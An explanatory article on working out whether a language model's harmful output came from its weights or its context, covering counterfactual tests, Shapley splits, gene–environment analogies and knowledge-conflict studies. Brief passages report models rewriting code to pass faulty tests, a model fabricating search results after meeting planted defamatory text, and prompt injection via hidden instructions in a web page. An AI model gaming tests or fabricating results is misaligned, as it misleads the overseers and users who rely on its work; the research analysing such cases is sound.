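# Weights or context: finding out why a language model produced a harmful output

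## What does it mean to say that a harmful output came from the weights or from the context?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. What it writes depends on its weights and its context. The weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an output, including instructions, questions, documents, search results and whatever the model has already written. When a model produces something harmful, such as a defamatory claim, dangerous advice or a destructive command, investigators usually want to know whether the weights or the context caused it, because the remedies differ. A company can delete a bad document or rewrite an instruction in minutes, but a fault in the weights is present everywhere the model is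 used and usually takes further training to correct.

In a harmless case from late 2025, Richard Weiss got Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about Claude's values. Willison (2026) recounts that the document was not in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places at the start of the context. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was part of Claude's training. The words therefore came from the weights, although Weiss still needed prompts to elicit them.

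### How weights and context produce an output

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, a work on tracing answers to passages in the context, accordingly write the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With the weights made explicit, the formula is:

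p(y | c, q; θ) = p(y₁ | c, q; θ) × p(y₂ | c, q, y₁; θ) × … × p(yₙ | c, q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, q for the query, c for the rest of the context, and y for an output of n tokens. The query is also part of the context, but the notation separates it because investigators often keep the query the same while they change the rest.

The same weights and context can give a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next, because software draws each token by chance. Each token also becomes input for the tokens after it, so an answer that happens to open with "Yes, she has a conviction" will probably continue differently from one that opens with "I could not confirm this".

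Every output depends on both the weights, θ, and the context. Given a query and no documents, a model still produces what researchers call its closed-book answer. With random weights, it would produce gibberish even from an inflammatory document. Because the weights always contribute, "it came from the context" makes sense as a comparison: with the same weights and a different context, the output would have been much less likely. "It came from the weights" means that the output would have been much less likely with different weights and the same context.

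### Dispositions

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem with ordinary objects. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) described the breaking of a struck glass as the joint effect of the striking and some property of the glass, which he called the causal basis of its fragility. The glass is fragile even when nobody strikes it.

The simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that a thing has a disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. One counterexample is a fragile glass wrapped in packing material, which would not break if struck. Another is a styrofoam dish, which is not fragile but would break if struck within earshot of someone who hates the sound and would tear the dish apart. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman therefore proposed that a thing has the disposition if it would do M in a suitable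 proportion of the situations that count as C.

Their account suits language models well, since a model's behaviour is already a matter of rates. A model's disposition is a stable tendency, carried by the weights, to respond in certain ways to certain contexts, and any single output is one observation of that tendency. The counterexamples also apply to models. A filter that blocks harmful replies works like the packing material. Lewis holds that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, so on his view two copies of the same weights do too, even if only one runs behind a filter. Faulty software around a model could also insert harmful text into a reply even though the model had no tendency to write that text.

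This definition affects how we assign blame. Lewis, following C.B. Martin, noted that dispositions can come in pairs. A yellow disc is disposed to cause a certain sensation in him, and he is disposed to have that sensation when he sees the disc. A misleading document and an easily misled model form such a pair, so being easily misled is a fact about the weights, even though it shows only when the model reads such a document. Training can change this disposition. OpenAI trained models on tasks in which instructions of different trust levels conflict, and the models became more robust to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as a web page or a tool's output.

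Measuring dispositions is harder than defining them. The encyclopedia objects to Manley and Wasserman's account because nobody has a clear way to weigh the possible situations against each other, and the same problem arises in practice. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the word "propensities" for systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, and point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a single score for such a tendency depends on the mix of situations in the test. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) sets the stricter condition that a measured profile describes a model only to the extent that it reappears across different questions, framings and tasks. Otherwise it may reflect only a habit of answering in a certain format.

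*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) shows why the condition matters. The study gave models written dilemmas about taking shortcuts, and then coding tasks with a faulty test that a correct program would fail. The model Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, yet it cheated in 83 of 120 coding episodes by rewriting its solution to pass the faulty test. Across all the models and levels of pressure in the study, stated willingness to cheat had almost no correlation with actual cheating (0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1), so the dilemmas alone would have been a very poor measure of the disposition to cheat.

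### Who writes the context

People often speak of "the prompt" as if one person had written it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list a much wider range of inputs for an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps by using tools, with each result added to its context. The main parts and their possible authors are these:

| Part of the context | Who may have written it |
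|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's developer, or an operator (a company that builds a product on the model) |
| User's messages and files | The user, or the third party or attacker whose text the user pasted or uploaded |
| Search results, web pages, emails, database entries | Third parties who may never have thought of the model, or attackers |
| Tool descriptions and tool results | The tool's maker, the source of the data it returns, or an attacker |
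| Stored memory | The model itself in earlier sessions, often from material that users or documents supplied |
| Earlier replies, reasoning and actions | The model itself |

Much of this is retrieved context, which comes from a search, a database, a tool or a memory store. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and adds them to the context before the model answers.

Model developers do not want all these authors to have equal power over the model. OpenAI trains its models to follow a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. Anthropic has a similar list for Claude: Anthropic, operators and end users. A web page's author is on neither list, but the page's text reaches the model as tokens in the same context as everyone else's instructions, so the model's tendency to treat that text differently has to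 come from training.

Ezell and colleagues class the system prompt as a "system factor", alongside training data, because it stays the same from one use to the next and can cause a whole class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok made it raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues add that the distinction between system and contextual factors can be unclear, and that analysts should choose the category that best helps them find a fix. In the formula above, however, the system prompt belongs to c, because an operator can edit it without changing θ.

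The context can also include text the model wrote itself. An agent may write a wrong assumption in its notes at step 3 and act on it at step 30. By then the assumption is part of the context, but the same weights produced it from an earlier context. An investigator who examines only step 30 will blame the notes and miss how the assumption got there.

### Information, trigger and missing refusal

The question of where a harmful output came from combines three questions: where its content came from, what triggered the behaviour on this occasion, and why the model did not refuse or at least hold back.

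Suppose a user is thinking of hiring a local builder and asks an assistant with web search what is known about her. The search returns five pages, including a forum post that falsely accuses the builder of fraud. In the system prompt, the operator has told the assistant to mention any controversies about people and businesses. The assistant replies that the builder has been convicted of fraud, without citing a source or expressing any caution.

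The information came from a third party's forum post, since the model produces nothing about this builder when search is switched off. The operator's line about controversies triggered the output. The user's question was neutral, and without that line the assistant would usually have described the builder's services and prices. The failure to show caution and refuse came from the weights, because training had left the model with only a weak tendency to check a serious accusation against a second source.

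Small changes to the story would change the answers. If the accusation concerned a famous politician and was common in the training data, the model might repeat it without searching, and the information would have come from the weights. If the forum post contained a hidden instruction to repeat the accusation, the post would supply both the information and the trigger. And if the operator's prompt had described all search results as already verified, the context would partly explain the model's lack of caution.

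When a model produces a harmful output instead of refusing, it may be doing what its developer trained it to do, in a case the developer had not foreseen. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that an assistant might cause harm simply by following instructions. Under the Spec's general rule, the model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer.

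Training a model to resist bad documents can go wrong in the opposite direction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating model behaviour, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 received search results with fake defamatory content about Anthropic and made up different results instead. According to the essay, Anthropic's closer look pointed to training that had taught the model to ignore suspected prompt injections, although the behaviour had looked like deception. The planted text triggered an output whose content came from the model.

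### The counterfactual test

A harmful output alone does not show what caused it. *Model Incrimination* points out that a worrying action can come from confusion as well as from bad intent, and the text may be identical in both cases. Most methods for telling causes apart therefore hold either the weights or the context fixed, change the other, and compare how often the behaviour occurs over many runs.

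For a behaviour B, such as repeating the accusation, let r(c, θ) be the total probability of all outputs that count as B, given context c, weights θ and a fixed query. To test the context, an investigator keeps θ, replaces c with an edited version c′, and estimates r(c, θ) − r(c′, θ). To test the weights, the investigator keeps c and compares r(c, θ) with r(c, θ′), where θ′ is another set of weights. The investigator estimates each rate by resampling, or running the model repeatedly from the same point and counting how often B occurs.

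In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the version that edits the context. Their system samples 30 responses to each prompt and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring the change in how often the behaviour occurs. In one case Google's model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameters had misleading names. Anyone can check this explanation by giving the parameters clearer names, which should make the error rare. The researchers trust the measured rates more than the written explanations, many of which they expect to be incomplete or partly wrong.

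The comparison needs enough runs, because if a behaviour occurs about half the time, 30 runs of each version can differ by up to about 25 percentage points through ordinary sampling error. The edit also has to change only one thing. Deleting the forum post removes the accusation, but it also shortens the context and leaves four pages instead of five. Replacing the post with a harmless one of the same length makes a cleaner comparison.

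*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* compares two models on the same coding tasks, with the context held fixed. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 episodes (69%) and explained the conflict with the faulty test in 70 of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its episodes and never explained the conflict. Since the tasks were the same, the difference must come from the models. The comparison doesn't show which part of their training was responsible, because two companies' models differ in almost everything. Comparing one model before and after a single change in training narrows down the cause.

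Researchers can also vary the model and the context together. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five persona instructions, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate", and scored all 25 combinations on how well they matched a set of values. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%. This is decent evidence that some tendencies persist when the instructions change. But the percentages depend on which personas and models were chosen, and the models' share would probably have been larger if the personas had been more alike.

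Applied to the builder, with invented numbers, the test might come out like this:

| Change | Side changed | Runs with the accusation, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82 |
| Harmless post in place of the accusing one | Context | 0 |
| No line about controversies in the system prompt | Context | 11 |
| Later version of the model, with extra training on unverified accusations | Weights | 6 |

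Each change removes all or most of the harm, but the changes address different questions: where the information came from (the forum post), what triggered the accusation (the operator's line), and why the model wasn't cautious (the extra training). They reduce the number of runs containing the accusation by 82, 71 and 76 respectively. These reductions cannot be shares of the blame, because they add up to 229 and only 82 runs originally contained the accusation.

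## Can the blame be divided into percentages?

The reductions in the builder example add up to more than the harm because the causes worked together. Most of the harmful answers needed all three of the forum post, the operator's line and the model's lack of caution, so removing any one of them prevents many of the same answers. Even if an investigator rescales the figures to add up to 100, a statement such as "70% weights and 30% context" usually has no single meaning, because it depends on unstated choices, such as which other model the investigator used for comparison.

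### One document and two models

Suppose a search tool sometimes returns a document containing dangerous medical advice. In this invented example, Model A gives a harmful answer to a certain question 1% of the time without the document and 40% of the time with it. Model B was trained more carefully, and its rates are 0.1% and 6.2%.

| Model | Without the document | With the document | Increase | Rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
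|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 39 points | 40 | 66 |
| B | 0.1% | 6.2% | 6.1 points | 62 | 66 |

The odds of an answer are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it does not. They rise 66-fold for both models, from 1/99 to 40/60 for model A and from 1/999 to 62/938 for model B.

The document therefore had a larger effect on A in percentage points, a larger effect on B as a ratio of rates, and the same effect on both in odds. All three comparisons are correct. Percentage points are best for counting harm. For every 100,000 people who ask the question, removing the document from the search results prevents about 39,000 harmful answers from A and 6,100 from B. Odds are more useful for asking whether B's training changed how strongly it reacts to the document. In this example the training didn't, because B started from a lower rate but the document multiplied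 the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor in both models.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when two exposures cause a disease. If both have an effect, their combined effect can't be both additive and multiplicative, so it is good practice to report results on both scales. The effects of separate causes have also failed to add up in tests of real language models, including an experiment on whistleblowing.

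### The Shapley split

Model B without the document gives the harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and model A with the document gives it 40% of the time. How much of this 39.9-point gap is due to the document, and how much to the model?

One way to divide the blame is to start with model B and no document, then change one thing at a time. Adding the document raises the rate from 0.1% to 6.2%, and switching to model A then raises it to 40%. In this order, the document accounts for 6.1 points, or 15% of the gap. If we switch models first, the rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, and adding the document then raises it to 40%. Now the document accounts for 39 points, or 98% of the gap.

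The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it, averages over all the possible orders:

- Document: (6.1 + 39) / 2 = 22.55 points
- Model: (33.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 17.35 points

These add up to 39.9, and as percentages they are 57% and 43%, but most of the split comes from a convention. Starting from B without the document, adding the document alone adds 6.1 points and changing the model alone adds 0.9. The other 32.9 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley rule gives half of them to each, although the four rates provide no evidence that half is the right amount.

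The percentages also change with the scale and the comparison. If we divide the gap in log odds, the document's share is 64% instead of 57%. If we use percentage points but replace B with a model that never gives the harmful answer, the share is 49%. If we compare A only with itself, it is 100%.

A Shapley split can still be a reasonable summary of the difference between two set-ups if the investigator names both. But it doesn't predict how much a repair would lower the rate. Removing the document from A would lower it by 39 points, not 22.55, and replacing A with B while keeping the document would lower it by 33.8, not 17.35.

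It also says little about any one harmful answer. Out of 100 runs of A with the document, about 40 are harmful, and we would expect about 1 without the document. If the document never prevents a harmful answer, then about 39 of the 40 needed it. By similar reasoning about 34 of the 40 needed A instead of B. Most of these answers needed both, and the four original rates tell an investigator more than the split does. (Courts sometimes divide fault into percentages, but those shares also express judgments about duty and conduct.)

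### Genes and environment

Biologists have had this argument about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (first published in 1974), Lewontin (2006) argued that when causes interact, we can't assign each of them a numerical share of a single event. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. For the same reason, it makes no sense to divide a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his environment.

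Lewontin distinguished this from finding out which of two alternative causes was at work, which may well have an answer. For example, an investigator can often establish whether a model wrote a harmful sentence or faulty software inserted it. Asking how much of the sentence came from the weights and how much from the document is more like asking about the bricks and mortar.

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober contrasted genes and environment with forces in physics. When two forces act on a particle, we can say how much each contributes to its acceleration, because each would produce a definite acceleration alone and these accelerations add together. But genes don't produce a height without an environment, just as a model's weights don't produce an answer without an input.

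The usual reply is that we can explain differences between cases even when we can't divide up a single case. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that it makes no sense to credit genes or environment for one organism's trait, but allows that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Similarly, if two copies of the same weights behave differently over many runs, the difference must come from their contexts or the software around them. The *EigenBench* percentages for personas and models also describe variation across 25 combinations, not any single answer.

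The standard way to calculate shares of variation, the analysis of variance, gives a result that depends on how common each cause is in the sample. Suppose a company tests models A and B equally often and includes the document in half of each model's runs. The document then accounts for 47% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers, the model for 28%, and their interaction for the remaining 25%. If the document is present in 95% of each model's runs, its share falls to 8% and the model's rises to 87%. The document affects each model as before, but it accounts for little of the variation because it is nearly always present.

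This matters when someone uses the shares to choose a repair. Lewontin pointed out that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0, meaning that genes account for all of its variation in a population, and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. For example, inborn errors of metabolism can be treated. In the company's second test, removing the document would cut A's rate from 40% to 1%, even though the document accounts for only 8% of the variation.

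*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* also rejects this method as a measure of causal importance, and the philosopher Northcott has proposed a different measure of causal strength. Lewontin preferred to study the norm of reaction, a table of what each genotype produces in each environment. This is impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same genotype in many environments. Language models are much easier to study this way, because anyone with the weights can run copies in as many contexts as the budget allows. The four rates for A and B are a very small norm of reaction.

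### When the document repeats what the model already knew

Sometimes either of two causes would have been enough for the same output, which is called overdetermination. Suppose a false rumour about a politician was common in a model's training data, and a search also returns an article that repeats it. The model repeats the rumour. Compare this with a different case, in which the model repeats a rumour only if it both remembers it and finds it in an article. The rates might look like this, again with invented numbers:

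| Case | Neither source | Article only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 0% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Both sources are needed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

When either source is enough to produce the harmful output, the model will still produce it if an investigator only deletes the article or only retrains the model to forget the rumour. The investigator might then conclude that neither source mattered. To discover that each was enough on its own, the investigator has to remove both and then restore them one at a time.

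The Shapley split gives each source 48 points in both cases, but the company has to fix both sources in the first case and only one in the second. A report of "50% weights, 50% context" could describe either case.

The wording of an answer may not show whether it came from a retrieved document or from the model's memory. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, note that when the document overlaps with the training data, a model can write text that looks faithful to it entirely from memory. They found that models' internal states differed between documents that were probably in the training data and documents that were not. But these are differences across many examples, and the method can't certify which source the model used for a particular answer.

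The same problem affects published percentages. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) reported in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* that models relied on about 70% contextual and 30% parametric knowledge. They gave nine models up to 50 short factual sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked for an answer about its topic. They broke each answer into single facts and classed a fact as contextual if it followed from the supplied sentences, and as parametric otherwise. In an answer about the Boeing 717, for instance, its two engines counted as contextual because the prompt mentioned them, while its passenger capacity counted as parametric because the prompt did not mention it.

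This is a reasonable way to count how much of an answer also appears in the context, but it doesn't measure what caused each sentence. Tao and colleagues chose Wikipedia because the models had probably trained on it, and on the five topics they compared, answers written without the supplied text closely matched it. A model could well have mentioned the two engines without being given the text. The 70% is an approximate figure for larger contexts. With ten supplied sentences, the contextual share was 69% for GPT-4o and only 24% for the small model Phi-3.

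### Weights as prior, context as evidence

Bayes's rule is another way to combine the two causes. Under this rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. On the Bayesian reading of language models, the weights supply the prior odds of a behaviour and the context supplies evidence that changes them. The invented document has a likelihood ratio of 66, so A's odds go from 1/99 to 66/99, a probability of 40%, and B's go from 1/999 to 66/999, a probability of 6.2%.

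Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this reading mainly on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers fitted a persona, such as a narcissistic one, and measured how likely it was to answer a new yes-or-no question in the same way. They also tried activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour. Their formula is:

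log odds of the behaviour = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the prior, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The researchers fitted b and the constants γ, α and a to the data. The constant α makes each additional example count for less, and steering has the same effect as changing the prior. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

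Effects that add up in log odds can look very uneven in percentages. Suppose a second document multiplies the odds by 66 again. A's rate rises 58 points, from 40% to 98%, and B's rises 75 points, from 6.2% to 81%. In percentage points, the first document affected A far more and the second affects B more, although each multiplied both models' odds by 66. In practice the second would probably add less, as the later examples did in the experiment. Even so, a model whose rate stays low after one bad document may be much closer to misbehaving often than that rate suggests.

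Lewontin made an exception for causes that simply add up. The example meets this condition on the log-odds scale, so the order of the changes no longer matters. That still doesn't separate the weights from the context, because a model also learns in training how strongly to treat a document as evidence. Suppose a model C starts at 1%, like A, but has learned to rely less on search results, so the same document multiplies its odds by only 6. Its rate with the document would be 5.7% instead of 40%. The prior and the document are the same as for A, so the whole difference comes from the weights.

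The Bayesian reading is also only an approximation. Bigelow and colleagues tested fairly small models, considered only two-way concepts, and fitted their formula to averages. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that a mathematical result behind this reading holds for an ideal predictor under specified assumptions about its training data, and does not cover arbitrary prompts. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models violated a condition that Bayesian predictors must meet when the order of observations is irrelevant.

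Even if a model behaves like a Bayesian, its current answer doesn't reveal how firmly it holds a belief. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) had nine open-weight models estimate the probability of a repeated yes-or-no outcome, then tracked how their estimates responded to further evidence. When the models were simply told a rate, their response depended on the question used to measure their belief. With one question, no new evidence moved the estimate, and with another, the stated rate counted for as much as 54 observations. Two models that both give a harmful answer 40% of the time may therefore respond quite differently to a correction.

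### Context as a temporary change to the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that a context has the same effect on part of a model as a certain change to its weights. This result seems at first to remove the distinction between weights and context.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network then begins by multiplying the result by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token without the document, and a + δ its output with the document. Then:

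W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With single numbers in place of matrices, let W = 2, a = 3 and δ = 1.5. With the document, the block computes 2 × (3 + 1.5) = 9. Without the document, it would get the same result if the weight were 3, since 3 × 3 = 9. The formula gives this weight increase of 1. For full matrices, many changes would work, and the formula gives the smallest one that provides the rest of the network with the same input. That change has rank one, so it alters the matrix's response along only one direction.

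The equivalence holds only if the vector a is not zero, and it requires a second adjustment in blocks where some information bypasses the feedforward network. The change also depends on the current token, so a program that used it would have to recalculate it for every new token. Dherin and colleagues call it "implicit" because the computer never carries it out. They checked the equivalence on a ten-layer transformer they had trained on linear regression, and the outputs of its layers agreed to about one part in a million. They could also combine the changes for many tokens into one fixed change, but only approximately, and they tested this on a single-layer model.

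Others have extended the result to more realistic models. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the original analysis from the last token and the first block to any token and any block. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the result to designs such as Gemma and Llama. In their test on Gemma 3, the model with altered weights and no prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt, as long as the arithmetic was precise enough. They caution that being able to rewrite a context as a weight change doesn't mean the model actually runs such a learning process.

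Weights and context still differ in practice, because the implicit change disappears when the document is removed, and the stored weights θ stay the same throughout. An investigator can therefore still hold θ fixed and edit the context.

The result also doesn't give the document its own share of the blame. The formula for ΔW contains W, and δ depends on the attention layer's weights, so the same document corresponds to a different change in each model.

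## When a document contradicts what a model learned, which one wins?

A knowledge conflict occurs when a model's context contradicts the answer the model would give without it. Since 2021, researchers have studied these conflicts by editing the context while keeping the weights fixed. Recent models usually adopt a document's answer if the document is plausible and it is their only source. They keep the learned answer more often if the fact is well known, if another document supports that answer, or if the user tells them to rely on their own knowledge.

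### The standard experiment

Most of these studies follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any document and record its closed-book answer.
2. Find or write a document that supports a different answer.
3. Ask the question again with the document in the context.
4. Count how often the model gives its original answer, the document's answer, or something else.

A single closed-book answer may be a guess. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, counted a fact as learned only if the model gave the same answer to several versions of the question and rejected the alternative. Without a closed-book test, a researcher can conclude that the document overrode a learned answer when the model had none. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that some small models almost never named a book's real author when the context named someone else. But those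 models couldn't name the author without the false statement either.

Many studies summarise the counts as a memorization ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it gives the document's substitute. If a model keeps its answer on 10% of questions, switches to the document's on 60% and says something else on 30%, the ratio is 10/70, or 14%. The ratio leaves out the third group, although a document can confuse a model into giving an answer that neither the document nor its training supports.

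### Results from 2021 to 2024

The ratio comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They replaced the right answer in passages with another name, date or number. After one such swap, a passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". They mainly tested versions of Google's T5 that they had trained to answer questions from one retrieved passage. These models kept the original answer on up to 20% of questions after training on one question set, and up to 75% after training on another.

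Much of this memory came from the question-answering training. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared there. Larger models relied on memory more. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. A fairly simple change in training could therefore remove most of the tendency to ignore the passage.

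Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with models that could read up to 100 passages, changing the answer in every passage that mentioned it. The ratio was 14.1% for a model trained and tested with one passage, and 3.6% for a model trained and tested with 100. The second model had probably learned to rely on its passages, because copying from them worked much better in training: a set of 100 passages contained the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 49% for a single passage. The number of passages read during the test doesn't explain the lower ratio as well, since a model trained with 100 passages and tested with only one had a ratio of just 1.5%.

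Memory mattered more when the passages contradicted each other. When Chen and colleagues changed the answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it, the model gave the original answer on 52% of questions and the substitute on 25%. After the researchers negated every sentence that supported an answer, turning "won" into "did not win", the model still gave that answer 71% of the time.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped names made passages too easy to dismiss. For example, a passage that calls London the capital of the USA but also mentions the Washington Monument still contains a clue to the right answer. They had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting false answers, and tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models often resisted the passages with swapped names but mostly accepted the fluent ones.

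They then varied how many passages supported each side. These are the memorization ratios on one set of questions:

| Passages in the context | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two against the learned answer | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Two for, two against | 63.3% | 75.4% |

Xie and colleagues call this tendency to favour the learned answer "confirmation bias". When given one passage supporting the learned answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 clearly showed this bias, but ChatGPT chose the contradicting passage slightly more often than not. The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. Llama2-7B kept its learned answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second.

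Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual design in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* by selecting questions that models had answered wrongly and supplying real documents with the right answer. Three open-weight models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases across six question sets. But the models did not always get the right answer from the document. Llama2-7B switched to a different wrong answer in 9% to 36% of cases.

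Models kept their wrong answer more often when the document mentioned it. In one example, a model's closed-book answer was that Beyoncé had headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, while the document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. The researchers also inserted wrong answers into documents after the words "Unrelated text". On one question set, this raised the rate at which Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer from 0.4% to 12.0%.

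### Why the studies seemed to disagree

*Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, calls these findings "seemingly contradictory". But the studies used different models, training methods and ways of making documents, and they tested different beliefs. A model has often learned little about the questions it gets wrong, so Kortukov and colleagues may have selected beliefs that were easy to change.

Later evidence partly supports this explanation. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Llama 4 Maverick adopted a contradicting answer on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference, though three of them adopted nearly every contradicting answer in that test.

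Jeripity Venkata proposes that earlier studies had mixed three situations. When a model receives only a document, the document's quality matters most. When the model's own answer is also in play, the main factor is how well it learned the fact. And when the instructions specify which source to use, they can override both. The experiment used 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and contradicted each answer with one confident sentence. A smaller test on 100 questions added an instruction to use the model's own knowledge. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer:

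| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

Every model adopted the document's answer on all 100 questions when told to use only the document. That instruction made a difference of 29 to 94 percentage points, more than any other factor in the study. The middle column is harder to interpret because the second message also included a warning that a new source disagreed. The warning could have made the models more cautious even if their earlier answer had no effect.

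Sun and colleagues had already tested the same facts in several tasks on six models and found that the effect of a contradiction depends on the task. Contradictions did little harm when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, but they lowered scores when the task required knowledge, even if the instructions named the source to use. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8 if the passage contained an implausible contradiction, and 33.7 if the contradiction was plausible. A plausible document can therefore change an answer even after the user has told the model not to rely on it.

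Other studies also found that plausibility matters. In tests of 31 models, Fouilhé and colleagues compared a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. The passage raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. *MillStone* (2025) describes a similar finding from ConflictBank, a collection of 533,000 claims with evidence, where reasonable-looking contradictions confused models more than explicit factual errors did.

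Well-learned facts are harder to override. Jeripity Venkata's two-message test used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a subject was. Claude adopted the false answer on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 72% of questions about well-known ones. Llama did so on 85% and 54%, while Gemini's rate was nearly the same for both. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear effect of this kind in 17 of the 31 models they tested, but none in the largest, Qwen3-32B. One possible reason is that models trained on enough text learn even rare facts well.

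The effect of the number of sources is harder to separate from other factors. Jeripity Venkata attributes the low ratios in the 2022 study to the many passages, but the 1.5% ratio with a single passage suggests that training mattered more. Repetition can also have an effect without adding evidence. When Sun and colleagues repeated a contradicting passage, models followed it about as well as, or better than, when the passage came with an explanation of why the learned answer was wrong.

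Small changes in wording can matter even more than these factors. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false statement about a capital city, then either asked for the capital or had the model complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". The rate at which it gave the learned answer differed by 95 percentage points between the two wordings. In Pythia-2.8B, placing 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. In some other models, the same text made false answers less common. These results make it hard to say that any model generally favors its context or what it learned. An investigator should repeat the test with the exact wording and layout of the original context.

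### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Counting how often a document changes the model's answer misses smaller effects. A document may raise the probability of a false answer from 5% to 40% without making it the most likely one. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines two scores that use the probabilities of all possible answers.

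The persuasion score measures how much a context c changes the answers to a question q about an entity e, such as a person or a place:

ψ(c, q(e)) = Σₐ p(a | c, q(e)) × log [ p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e)) ]

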